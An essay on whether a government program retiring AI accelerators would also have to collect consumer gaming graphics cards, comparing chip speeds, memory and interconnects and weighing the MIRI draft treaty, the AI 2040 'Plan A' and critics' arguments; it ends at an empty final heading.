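# Whether gaming GPUs must be part of an AI chip retirement program

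## What a retirement program is and what counts as a gaming GPU

An AI chip retirement program would take existing AI accelerators out of unrestricted use. AI accelerators are the chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models; the best known is Nvidia's H100. A government would buy the chips, destroy them or hold them in supervised storage. The idea comes from people who want to halt the most advanced AI because they think it could escape human control. They focus on chips because they consider them the easiest part of the AI business to find and count. No country has enacted a retirement program, and no treaty requires one.

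Gaming graphics cards complicate the idea of a retirement program. Suppose a government has bought and shredded every accelerator in its country's data centers, but a teenager still has a gaming PC with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090. That card does the same arithmetic as an H100 at about a third of the speed, and gamers own very large numbers of cards like it. If the program must include these cards, it has to extend from data centers to people's homes. If it leaves them out, its designers have to explain why they could not be combined to do what the shredded chips did.

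### Destruction, buyback and storage

People who propose retirement mean different things by it. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

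Their default is storage, in which owners keep legal title to their chips but must house any cluster faster than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspectors. The largest data centers could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters would move their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The chips could keep running existing AI models. If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, the operator must switch it off.

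In the draft, buybacks are a way to fill those facilities. Governments could buy chips outright or reward owners who bring them in, for instance with subsidized electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them secretly.

Destruction, unlike the other measures, can't be reversed. Scher and colleagues permit it only under supervision. Inspectors must certify it, nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission, and a dead chip counts as a working one until the certificate is issued. They favor keeping the chips over wholesale destruction because stored chips could keep providing valuable AI services. They also give the argument for destruction, which is that a country that abandoned the agreement could resume quickly if its chips were in storage. If the chips and their supply chain were gone, rebuilding might take a decade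 or more, which would give other governments time to step in.

Advocates of destroying AI chips usually want to close the most advanced chip factories as well, and sales figures support their position. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the chips sold over the next twelve months would have more combined computing power than all those sold before. A country that destroyed its chips while the factories kept running would soon have as much computing power as before.

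Storage and destruction are very different for a cloud company, because a stored chip can still earn money, but they are nearly the same for a gamer. A graphics card in a monitored warehouse can't run games on a home screen except through a streaming service, which adds delay. A household that hands over its card for storage has lost it, and all that remains to be decided is how much the household is paid.

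### What training takes

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input such as a passage of text into a prediction, usually of the next word. Training is the search for good values of these parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the actual next words, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Almost all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and each matrix multiplication consists of a huge number of ordinary multiplications and additions.

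A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one of those multiplications or additions on decimal numbers. Researchers use the total to measure the size of a training run, and they estimate it with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

Strictly, the last term is the number of tokens, the word fragments that models work with. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to trace the error back. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and dividing a run's FLOP by the hardware's FLOP/s gives the time the run would take if the hardware never idled.

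The largest AI training runs now use far more computation than they did in 2018. Bhatia (2026), in the New York Times article *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018 at 1.8 × 10^19 operations, GPT-4 of 2023 at 2.1 × 10^25, and GPT-6 Astra of 2026 at nearly 10^27. The GPT-6 Astra figure is the best current number for frontier scale, meaning the amount of computation in the largest runs. It is about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, an earlier record holder from Elon Musk's AI company.

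Not all strong models need that much compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) pointed to a statement by Anthropic that most of its Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A bigger run also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. This matters for gaming cards because the less compute a dangerous model needs, the fewer chips it takes to train one.

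Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the frontier and slightly below DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model that they estimate used 3 × 10^24. They estimate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would take two years to reach the threshold. On the same assumptions, a single H100 would take 32 years and an RTX 4090 about 96. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about four months and one RTX 4090 about 96,000 years. One gaming card therefore doesn't threaten any ceiling under discussion, and the dispute is over what a great many of them could do.

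That depends on memory and the links between chips as well as speed. A chip can only work quickly on numbers stored in its own fast memory, which on a graphics card is called video memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model above fills 200 gigabytes (GB) before training begins. Training adds several times that amount, because the computer must also store the corrections for each parameter and a running history of them. No single chip of the H100's generation has that much memory. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times a second. They also run several copies of the model on different text and merge the corrections after each step. Both methods move a great deal of data, so if the links between chips are slow, the chips spend their time waiting for data and the cluster trains slowly, even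 if the chips themselves are fast.

### An H100 beside the cards in people's PCs

Proposals for controlling chips need a common unit, and two are in use. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, which Scher and colleagues fix at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Total Processing Performance, or TPP, comes from American export rules, and its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

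MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step contains two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so without the correction a manufacturer or regulator could double a chip's apparent speed by changing the format.

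Gaming cards should be compared with AI chips by the speed of their matrix units, because training runs mostly on those. Recent Nvidia cards have both matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, and general-purpose units called shaders. Reviewers and shops usually quote the shader speed, which is about 83 trillion FLOP/s for the RTX 4090 and makes it look faster than the H100, at about 67 trillion. On the matrix units, the 4090 reaches 330 trillion FLOP/s, about four times its shader speed, while the H100 reaches 990 trillion.

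The speeds below are Nvidia's ratings for the matrix units, without the doubled figures it advertises for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. The GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, represents recent data-center chips, and its figures are per GPU.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Direct chip-to-chip link | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
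| H100 (data center) | 990 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | about $25,000 |
| GB200 (data center) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 186 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | $33,000–42,000 |
| RTX 3060 (gaming) | 51 | about 800 | 12 GB | 360 GB/s | none | $329 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330 | about 5,300 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | none | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 419 | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | none | $1,999 |

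The data-center chip prices are Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers pay on average. The gaming card prices are Nvidia's launch prices, and shops have often charged more for the two faster cards.

The gaming cards fall short of the H100 by roughly similar proportions on each measure. An RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's speed and 30% of its memory and memory speed. An RTX 5090 has 42% of the speed, 40% of the memory and a little over half of the memory speed. So it is fair to call a 4090 a third of an H100 as long as each chip works alone.

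Gaming GPUs and AI chips differ in how they connect to other chips. Every H100 has a 900 GB/s connection to the GPUs around it, and Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks that link 72 GPUs at twice that speed. Nvidia dropped the equivalent connector from its gaming cards with the 4090's generation. Two 4090s in one PC have to exchange data through the motherboard's expansion slots, at 64 GB/s at best, and two 4090s in different houses have only the internet. To match the arithmetic throughput of one H100, a buyer needs three 4090s and has to split the work among them over a connection about fourteen times slower than the H100's.

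Prices suggest how much this matters to people who train models professionally. At launch prices, a trillion FLOP/s costs about $5 on a 4090 and about $25 on an H100. Part of the gap is profit, since Epoch AI puts Nvidia's overall margin on its GPUs at about 75%. The rest is what buyers will pay for memory, links and equipment made to run day and night. The H200 is a later version of the H100 whose main improvement is its memory (141 GB instead of 80), and Epoch estimates that the extra memory alone could justify a price about $4,000 higher.

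Scher and colleagues measure chips by operations per second (FLOP/s) because they think other features matter less. That is a reasonable simplification for training on data-center chips, which all have large memories and fast links. It works less well for comparing those chips with gaming cards, and worse still for inference, which is running a model that has already been trained. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in inference performance can be much larger than FLOP/s would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its inference index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Counting gaming cards in H100-equivalents will therefore tend to overstate their usefulness for AI, and the error grows with the size of the model.

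### Where the line runs

Gaming GPUs and AI chips are similar because games and neural networks both need thousands of small calculations done side by side. To draw a game, a computer has to work out the color of millions of pixels dozens of times a second, and each pixel takes much the same short calculation as the next. Graphics chips were developed to do these calculations in parallel, and in the early 2010s researchers began training neural networks on ordinary gaming cards. Nvidia later added matrix units to its data-center chips, and in 2018 it added them to gaming cards as well. Games now use these units routinely. For example, a feature called DLSS renders each frame at low resolution and uses a small neural network to fill in the detail. A manufacturer could not remove these AI circuits from a modern gaming card without making it worse at games.

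Gaming GPUs often use the same silicon as professional and data center cards. Nvidia uses the RTX 4090's chip design in the L40, a data center card with twice the memory, and the RTX 5090's design in a professional card with 96 GB. The versions differ in memory, cooling and price, and the license for Nvidia's gaming drivers forbids using them in data centers.

The type of memory is a clearer physical difference. The H100 and its successors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips mounted right beside the processor, while current gaming cards use cheaper memory spread around the circuit board. Scher and colleagues say an inspector could recognize today's AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and specialized matrix units. A modern gaming card has the matrix units but not the HBM. Even this difference reflects current market practice and could change. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics,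 sold gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019.

The MIRI draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", plus hardware made for other purposes that people can effectively repurpose, which would include a 4090. It states that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest, and it relies on the total speed of a cluster instead. Epoch AI sorts chips by product, counting the flagship data-center models and leaving out gaming GPUs, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them.

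Several products on sale don't fit neatly into either class. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has 128 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090, but is much slower. The larger DGX Station is a desktop computer with a Blackwell data-center chip. Workstation cards for film studios and engineers are as fast as the best gaming cards and have several times the memory.

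Among game consoles, the PlayStation 5 has a graphics chip of about 10 trillion FLOP/s at ordinary precision and no separate matrix units, so it would add little to any count of AI hardware, although the later Pro model has circuits for a neural network that sharpens the picture. Laptops are harder to classify. In most of them, the graphics processor is a modest part of the main chip and shares its memory. Apple's most expensive laptops work the same way but offer up to 128 GB of shared memory, so they can hold models far too big for a 5090 and run them slowly. Whether the gaming card or the laptop is the greater concern therefore depends on whether hardware is ranked by speed or by the size of the model it can hold.

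## The case for collecting gaming cards

Anyone who wants a retirement program to take gaming cards has to explain why taking the accelerators, which are faster and much easier to find, would not be enough. Several people who want to halt advanced AI have supplied parts of the answer, mostly while writing about AI chips in general. Put together, their case is:

1. Once the data-center chips are gone, gaming cards are most of the AI-capable hardware that remains, so their share of the danger rises.
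2. AI methods improve, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computation each year.
3. A program meant to last for decades has to work in its last year as well as its first.
4. A single failure could be catastrophic and impossible to undo.

If all four are right, people could use the gaming cards a program leaves in homes to build what the program is meant to prevent.

### After the data centers close

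A secret developer's capabilities depend on the total amount of computing power within reach. Suppose gaming cards hold a tenth of a country's AI computing power. If the government removes every accelerator, the cards' share of what remains rises to nearly 100%, but the cards can do no more than they could before. The rising share is therefore weak evidence by itself for collecting them.

AI companies don't train their large models on gaming cards today because they can buy or rent better chips. A retirement program would remove that option, giving anyone determined to continue a much stronger reason to work out how to train on cards with little memory and slow connections. The fact that nobody has trained a frontier model on gaming cards is therefore weak evidence that nobody would try once better chips were gone.

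### Better methods and a long program

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He starts from a regime like the one in MIRI's draft treaty and cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If that continues, he writes, controls based on computing power would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

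Better methods also reduce the number of gaming cards a developer would need. A frontier run would take 96,000 years on a single RTX 4090, or about one year on 96,000 of them. If better methods cut the computation a hundredfold, 960 cards could finish in the same time, and if they cut it ten-thousandfold, about ten could. These figures assume that the cards work together without losing efficiency, so they understate the number needed when the cards are in different houses.

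Some supporters of a halt think someone could in principle train a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, on a laptop, because the human brain learns on very little power. Others who also worry about AI reply that evolution did much of the brain's learning in advance, so a laptop starting from nothing would have a far harder task. Those who take the laptop possibility seriously think a permanent stop would require destroying every chip that could run the finished AI. They don't expect governments to go that far, and they value limits on data centers mainly as a way to gain time.

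*AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development together. In the discussion of the scenario, a reader argued that if AI researchers can still communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This argument supports restricting research at least as much as collecting hardware.

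The record shows that methods improve, but it is less clear that they would keep improving at the past rate under a halt. Peter Barnett's proposed regime would restrict research into better methods. Some forecasters also expect methods to improve at roughly half their usual pace if the supply of computing power stopped growing, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

The requirement that a program work in its last year is a standard for judging it, so no measurement could confirm or refute it. Someone could accept the standard and still exempt gaming cards for now, reasoning that a government can amend its program later. Barnett answers that the warning that a change is needed may not come in time. He finds no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before tracking them becomes hopeless, or what abilities a model will have before it exists, so he recommends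 acting early.

His own recommendations for acting early concern AI chips. He wants governments to look for existing stockpiles, limit direct sales to small buyers and require location tracking in the next generation of chips. He thinks new production is much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold. The same reasoning supports controls on new gaming cards more strongly than a search for old ones.

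### One failure

Ordinary regulators accept some failures, because a bad batch of medicine harms a limited number of people and the manufacturer can recall the rest. Peter Barnett argues that a dangerous AI model would be different because training creates many copies on many chips, so its developer could not prove to other countries that every copy was gone. A frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it.

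Gaming cards could also run models that have already been trained. Barnett puts the parameters of the best openly published models at about one terabyte, which would just fit in the combined memory of 32 RTX 5090s. Without direct links between them, the cards would run such a model slowly. Still, if a dangerous model leaked, a program built to prevent training would have come too late, and the cards would matter because they could run it.

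Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a stark version of the argument about failure. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, who would need at least $270,000 to buy nine of the chips, whereas "Erring too high means everyone dies."

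Written out, this is a comparison of expected costs. Collecting gaming cards is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm of the catastrophe > cost of collecting

If the harm is the death of eight billion people, cutting its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. That would justify a good deal of inconvenience to gamers. But nobody has measured how much collecting the cards would reduce the risk, and it might even increase the risk if anger over confiscated cards brought down a program that had already removed the accelerators.

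Yudkowsky and Soares also don't apply their argument to ordinary gamers. Their suggested limit is eight H100s, which are as fast as 24 RTX 4090s, so it wouldn't affect a household with one card, or even several. They are worried about how much computing power one person can put together.

Some supporters of international AI control accept imperfect enforcement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in sites open to its auditors. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% would be 15,000. Linked together, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run, the limit in the MIRI draft, in less than a day on that draft's assumptions. This is acceptable under Plan A because the plan lets AI advance under a gradually rising ceiling and aims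 to stop either country from secretly pulling ahead. A program meant to prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous model could leave far fewer chips uninspected. The choice between these approaches depends on how much risk is tolerable, which is a value judgment, and on whether a covert model could kill everyone, which is an empirical question that nobody can safely test.

### A broader net

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, by the AI researcher David Krueger (2026), is the proposal that comes closest to including consumer hardware. Krueger wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks this is feasible because so few companies can produce the chips or the machines needed to make them. TSMC in Taiwan owns the most advanced factories, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they need. Governments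 would compensate the companies and buy back chips missing from official records, perhaps at well above their market price.

Krueger writes that governments might need to "cast a broader net" than this to capture enough computing power, and that the work would get harder the further back in chip history they went. He expects consumers to lose little besides AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were reversed, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. He also thinks the effort is bound to miss something and will become less effective the longer governments wait. He accepts that preventing a revival might mean surveillance of people who had worked in the industry, but nothing close to mass surveillance.

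Krueger doesn't say which chips a broader net would include, and he never mentions gaming cards. His claim about consumers is plausible for phones and laptops but wrong for people who play demanding games. Nvidia's flagship gaming card of 2016, the GTX 1080, runs at about 9 trillion FLOP/s, while the RTX 5090 reaches about 105 trillion on the comparable shader measure. A ten-year rollback would also remove every gaming card with matrix units, which first appeared in 2018. That would make the rollback effective against AI training, and gamers would notice it immediately.

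In a buyback, the government would mostly be paying for cards whose owners never intended to train AI models. Someone building a secret stock for training would be the last to sell. The buyback could still help by leaving fewer cards for that person to acquire.

### The critics' version

People who oppose any AI halt use nearly the same premises to argue against having a program at all. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher) makes this argument carefully in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He starts from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. It is also the limit in the MIRI draft, and 96 RTX 4090s could perform it in about a year if they worked together perfectly.

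He adds that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary progress might bring the price back down. Better methods come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would require policing what people normally regard as free speech. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, just as tax havens profit from undercutting other countries' taxes. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He agrees that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but in 2023 he was not convinced that one was imminent.

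The step about hardware prices is the weakest part of his argument against a retirement program. Prices have fallen since 1945 because manufacturers kept building better factories. Krueger's plan would close the leading factories, which might end that trend. The point about ideas is stronger, because anyone can copy a published method.

Other critics argue that controls on AI chips have no natural stopping point. Advocates often compare the chips to uranium, which governments already track. The critics respond that a power plant turns uranium into electricity, and nobody has to monitor the people who use the electricity. A chip is itself the general-purpose tool, so controlling it means controlling what its owner can do. They add that AI chips are only tuned versions of chips that billions of people own. If the government restricts today's AI chips, they expect manufacturers to sell something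 just below the limit and the government to lower the limit in response, with gaming cards the obvious next step, until it covers every computer.

Alexander replies to this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He compares Plan A's rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but hasn't produced a police state. Plan A would leave existing phones and laptops alone. At present growth rates, Alexander expects production of consumer hardware to reach about twice its current level in the mid-2030s. As it approached that level, governments might cap it with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. He therefore accepts that controls might reach consumer products, but through manufacturers and prices rather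 than home searches. It is doubtful whether engineers could design a chip that can't train AI without making it worse at games.

### Whether the conclusion follows

None of the four premises is specific to gaming cards. If a government collected all gaming cards, most of the remaining hardware would be laptops, consoles and phones, methods would still be improving, and one failure could still be fatal. The argument that gaming cards must be collected because some danger remains would therefore also apply to laptops. Anyone who would exempt laptops accepts some remaining risk, and has to explain why the program should still collect gaming cards.

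The critics also infer too much from the danger that gaming cards would still pose. That danger shows that a program needs some response to the cards, but not that it must control them. Peter Barnett lists several possible responses if people learn to train dangerous models on many small clusters. Governments could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, lower the number of chips allowed in one, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for secret projects. He acknowledges that smaller limits would be more intrusive and that competent adversaries might hide their traffic. To show that collection is necessary, its supporters would need evidence that these measures leave too much risk and that collection would leave less.

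Collecting gaming cards could make a difference only if training a dangerous model took many cards, but no more than someone could gather. If one card were enough, even a program that collected 99% of them would leave far too many. Where collection did help, it would mostly delay a dangerous model. If a government collected 90% of all gaming cards, and this cut the number a secret developer could gather by the same proportion, the developer's largest possible training run would shrink tenfold. At the rates of improvement that Peter Barnett cites, better methods would make up for that in seven months to two years. If restrictions on research halved the pace of improvement, the delay would double.

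## The case for leaving gaming cards with their owners

People who would exempt gaming cards accept that the cards can do AI arithmetic. They argue that a program can leave some of this hardware alone because training a dangerous model takes a great deal of it working together. The MIRI draft of November 2025 exempts small holdings of any chip, so a household could keep its gaming card, which is too slow on its own to matter. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, leaves consumer hardware alone for now and would step in only if manufacturers began making much more of it.

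### An exemption by size

The draft has separate rules for training runs and for chips. Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling of 10^24 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could carry out smaller runs without telling the authorities. On the draft's assumptions, an RTX 4090 would have to run continuously for almost a year to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist with one card is unlikely to cross that line by accident.

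A lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Governments can't stop people from running the many models whose parameters developers have published, but they can forbid large modifications. Small adjustments that a gamer might make to a published model at home would stay legal.

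The chip rule requires monitored facilities for any set of chips that is collectively faster than 16 H100s, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their computers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on one job. The bandwidth threshold is deliberately higher than ordinary internet speeds. Owners can keep smaller sets at home, provided they don't combine them into a larger cluster, move them from site to site to avoid inspectors, or use them for prohibited training. Sixteen H100s are as fast as 48 RTX 4090s, so a family with one gaming PC, or even five, is far below the limit.

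The number 16 comes partly from how long a cluster of that size would take to break the rules on training:

16 chips × 990 trillion FLOP/s × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The 2 is for 8-bit arithmetic and the 0.5 is for chips running at half their rated speed, both of which the draft assumes. The owner of such a cluster could break the reporting rule in about a week, but would have to run the machines in secret for two years to exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept the weaker protection at the lower threshold because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far been harmless.

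The draft's limit is also meant to be one that ordinary people don't run into. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. This reason is weaker for gaming cards, because the draft's formula counts only speed and would treat 48 RTX 4090s, which cost about $77,000 at their launch price, as equal to 16 H100s. The 4090s' slow connections would make them a much worse training cluster.

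Finally, the table below gives the draft's estimates of how hard it is to find small clusters, with an added column that converts H100s into RTX 4090s by speed. The last column shows when the authorities should have registered all clusters of each size, counting from the day the agreement takes effect.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Same speed in RTX 4090s | Days to 10^22 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
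|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.2 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 48 | 7.3 | 731 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 117 | 11,691 | Never |

A data center with 10,000 H100s occupies a large building with its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat for satellites to detect. A single H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so neither a satellite nor the power company would notice it. To find clusters near the 16-chip threshold, governments would have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, payments to owners who come forward, and undercover operations against illegal traders. Scher and colleagues expect even that threshold to be challenging to enforce. Their treaty text gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, but their schedule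 allows two years for the smallest.

The "Never" in the bottom row reflects a policy choice as well as a practical difficulty, since no rule would require the owner of one H100 to register it. The draft would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which would include an order for three RTX 5090s but not two. It doesn't require registration of every such sale, partly because Scher's team expects few loose chips to remain once governments have cataloged the clusters. That expectation is reasonable for H100s, which companies buy in bulk, but not for gaming cards, because shops sell them one at a time and nearly all of them would be loose.

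### Where to set the line, and for how long

Some readers of the draft think a limit of 16 H100s is too strict. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training run of 2025, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the same critic's calculation, a private owner with 64 H100s would still need about 50 years even if methods became ten times more efficient. Whether 16 is too strict depends on which training run the limit has to prevent. The MIRI ceiling is 500 times lower than the 2025 record, and 64 H100s would reach it in six months.

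On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight H100s, which would need about four years to reach the ceiling. The website also hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text with the same limit of 16. According to a footnote in that version, 16 is twice the number the book treats as clearly safe but is likely to be safe for some time yet. The November draft would let its technical agency lower the limit, perhaps to eight. In an emergency the agency's head could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

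If methods improve threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the cluster threshold would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single gaming card, the RTX 4090, in about three and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so."

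To avoid that, they would ban research that makes training more efficient. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so the ban would restrict a small profession rather than the public. Yudkowsky and Soares want a research ban for the same reason. They expect that people could find more efficient methods by studying existing models, even if nobody built new ones. The exemption for gaming cards would therefore last only as long as the research ban holds. The agency would have time to react if ideas leaked out slowly, but it might not after a sudden advance. Scher's team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold in one step.

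If the research ban failed, supporters of an agreement would have to decide which computer hardware in people's homes it should cover. Some could accept a ban on the fastest gaming cards but not on laptops. The distinction is sensible, because many people need a laptop for work or school and hardly anyone needs an RTX 5090. It also shows that some supporters of the exemption for gaming cards would drop it for the fastest ones if the agreement depended on it.

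### Cards not yet sold

The draft protects the cards people already own better than the ones they might buy later. It requires governments to track every new AI chip from the factory until a monitored facility installs it. The draft's definition of an AI chip is loose enough that officials could count new gaming cards, and shops could then no longer sell them to households. Officials probably wouldn't do this, because gaming cards lack high-bandwidth memory. Desktop GPUs that Nvidia advertises for AI work are more likely to count.

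Gamers in countries outside the agreement would be worse off. The draft forbids members to export any chip of the 28-nanometer manufacturing generation or later to a non-member without authorization. Manufacturers reached that generation around 2011, so the rule covers every gaming card people would want to buy now. The rule is partly meant to encourage countries to join, and gamers would bear some of the consequences if their country refused.

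The draft also somewhat reduces demand for gaming cards by mostly storing accelerators rather than destroying them. A student or company that wants to run an existing model could rent a chip in a monitored facility instead of buying several gaming cards. If a retirement program destroyed the accelerators, gaming cards would become the best hardware left for both legal and illegal AI work. Demand for them would rise, and someone buying 30 cards would attract less suspicion because more people would have an innocent reason to buy that many.

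### A limit on future production

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. In the plan's scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the team behind the paper. Timewell (2026) reports that Dean, a team member, led the modeling of computing power and Halstead the modeling of secret projects. Scott Alexander rewrote some sections but says he is not a listed co-author. The team released the plan in July 2026 and was still correcting it in September.

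In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that owners of phones and laptops would need no license under Plan A. He doesn't mention gaming cards, but they count as consumer hardware under his distinction between AI chips and ordinary hardware. He suggests price as a quick test, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and a cheaper device therefore doesn't contain a chip of that kind. The test works for spotting H100s but is a poor measure of a gaming card's performance, since an RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's speed at a small fraction of the price.

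The exemption rests mainly on an estimate of how many devices a secret project would need. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not without anyone noticing.

The estimate combines devices of very different speeds. A gaming card is many times faster than a phone, so an organizer would want gaming cards first. If they hold a large share of the world's consumer computing power, the organizer could ignore most phones and laptops and recruit far fewer people. The share of computing power a project needs is therefore a better measure of the danger than the share of devices, and that share depends on how many gaming cards are in use.

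Plan A expects the exemption to weaken if people own far more hardware, for instance because advanced AI has made the economy grow very fast. It calls for new rules once consumer production doubles, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s, or sooner in such a boom. He admits that a doubling may sound dangerously close in a field where computing power grows exponentially, but says consumer hardware is growing much more slowly than AI hardware.

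Under cap-and-trade, governments would limit how much consumer hardware manufacturers could produce each year and issue tradable permits for that amount. A company that wanted to make more would have to buy permits from one that made less, and would pass the cost on to its customers. Alexander compares the effect to a temporary tax that would hold demand at roughly its 2034 level. If each permit covered a fixed amount of computing power, an RTX 5090 would need many more permits than a phone, and gamers would pay most of the tax. Plan A uses a similar system for computing power in general. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, say the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens.

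The alternative to permits is redesigned chips that can't train AI. Governments could also combine the two, capping ordinary chips while letting companies make unlimited redesigned ones. Manufacturers would then have a reason to develop the new chips quickly, since they could sell them without permits.

A trigger based on production has two weaknesses. It measures how many devices are made each year, but a secret project could use any device still in use, and people would keep using old cards for years after a cap took effect. The trigger also ignores better methods, which, at a threefold improvement each year, achieve as much in under eight months as a doubling of hardware. Plan A would make some of those methods available to anyone with a large collection of gaming cards, because it requires AI companies to publish the research behind their models so that rivals with equal computing power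 can build comparable ones.

Plan A can tolerate this because, as its ceiling rises, a hidden project would probably produce a weaker model than the ones already in public use. Some of its supporters acknowledge that a secret group with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a large one if everyone else had given up their chips. A retirement program would create that situation, so it would need a larger margin of safety than Plan A's rule for consumers provides, through either an earlier limit on production or better ways to detect groups of cards.

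### Good at games and poor at AI

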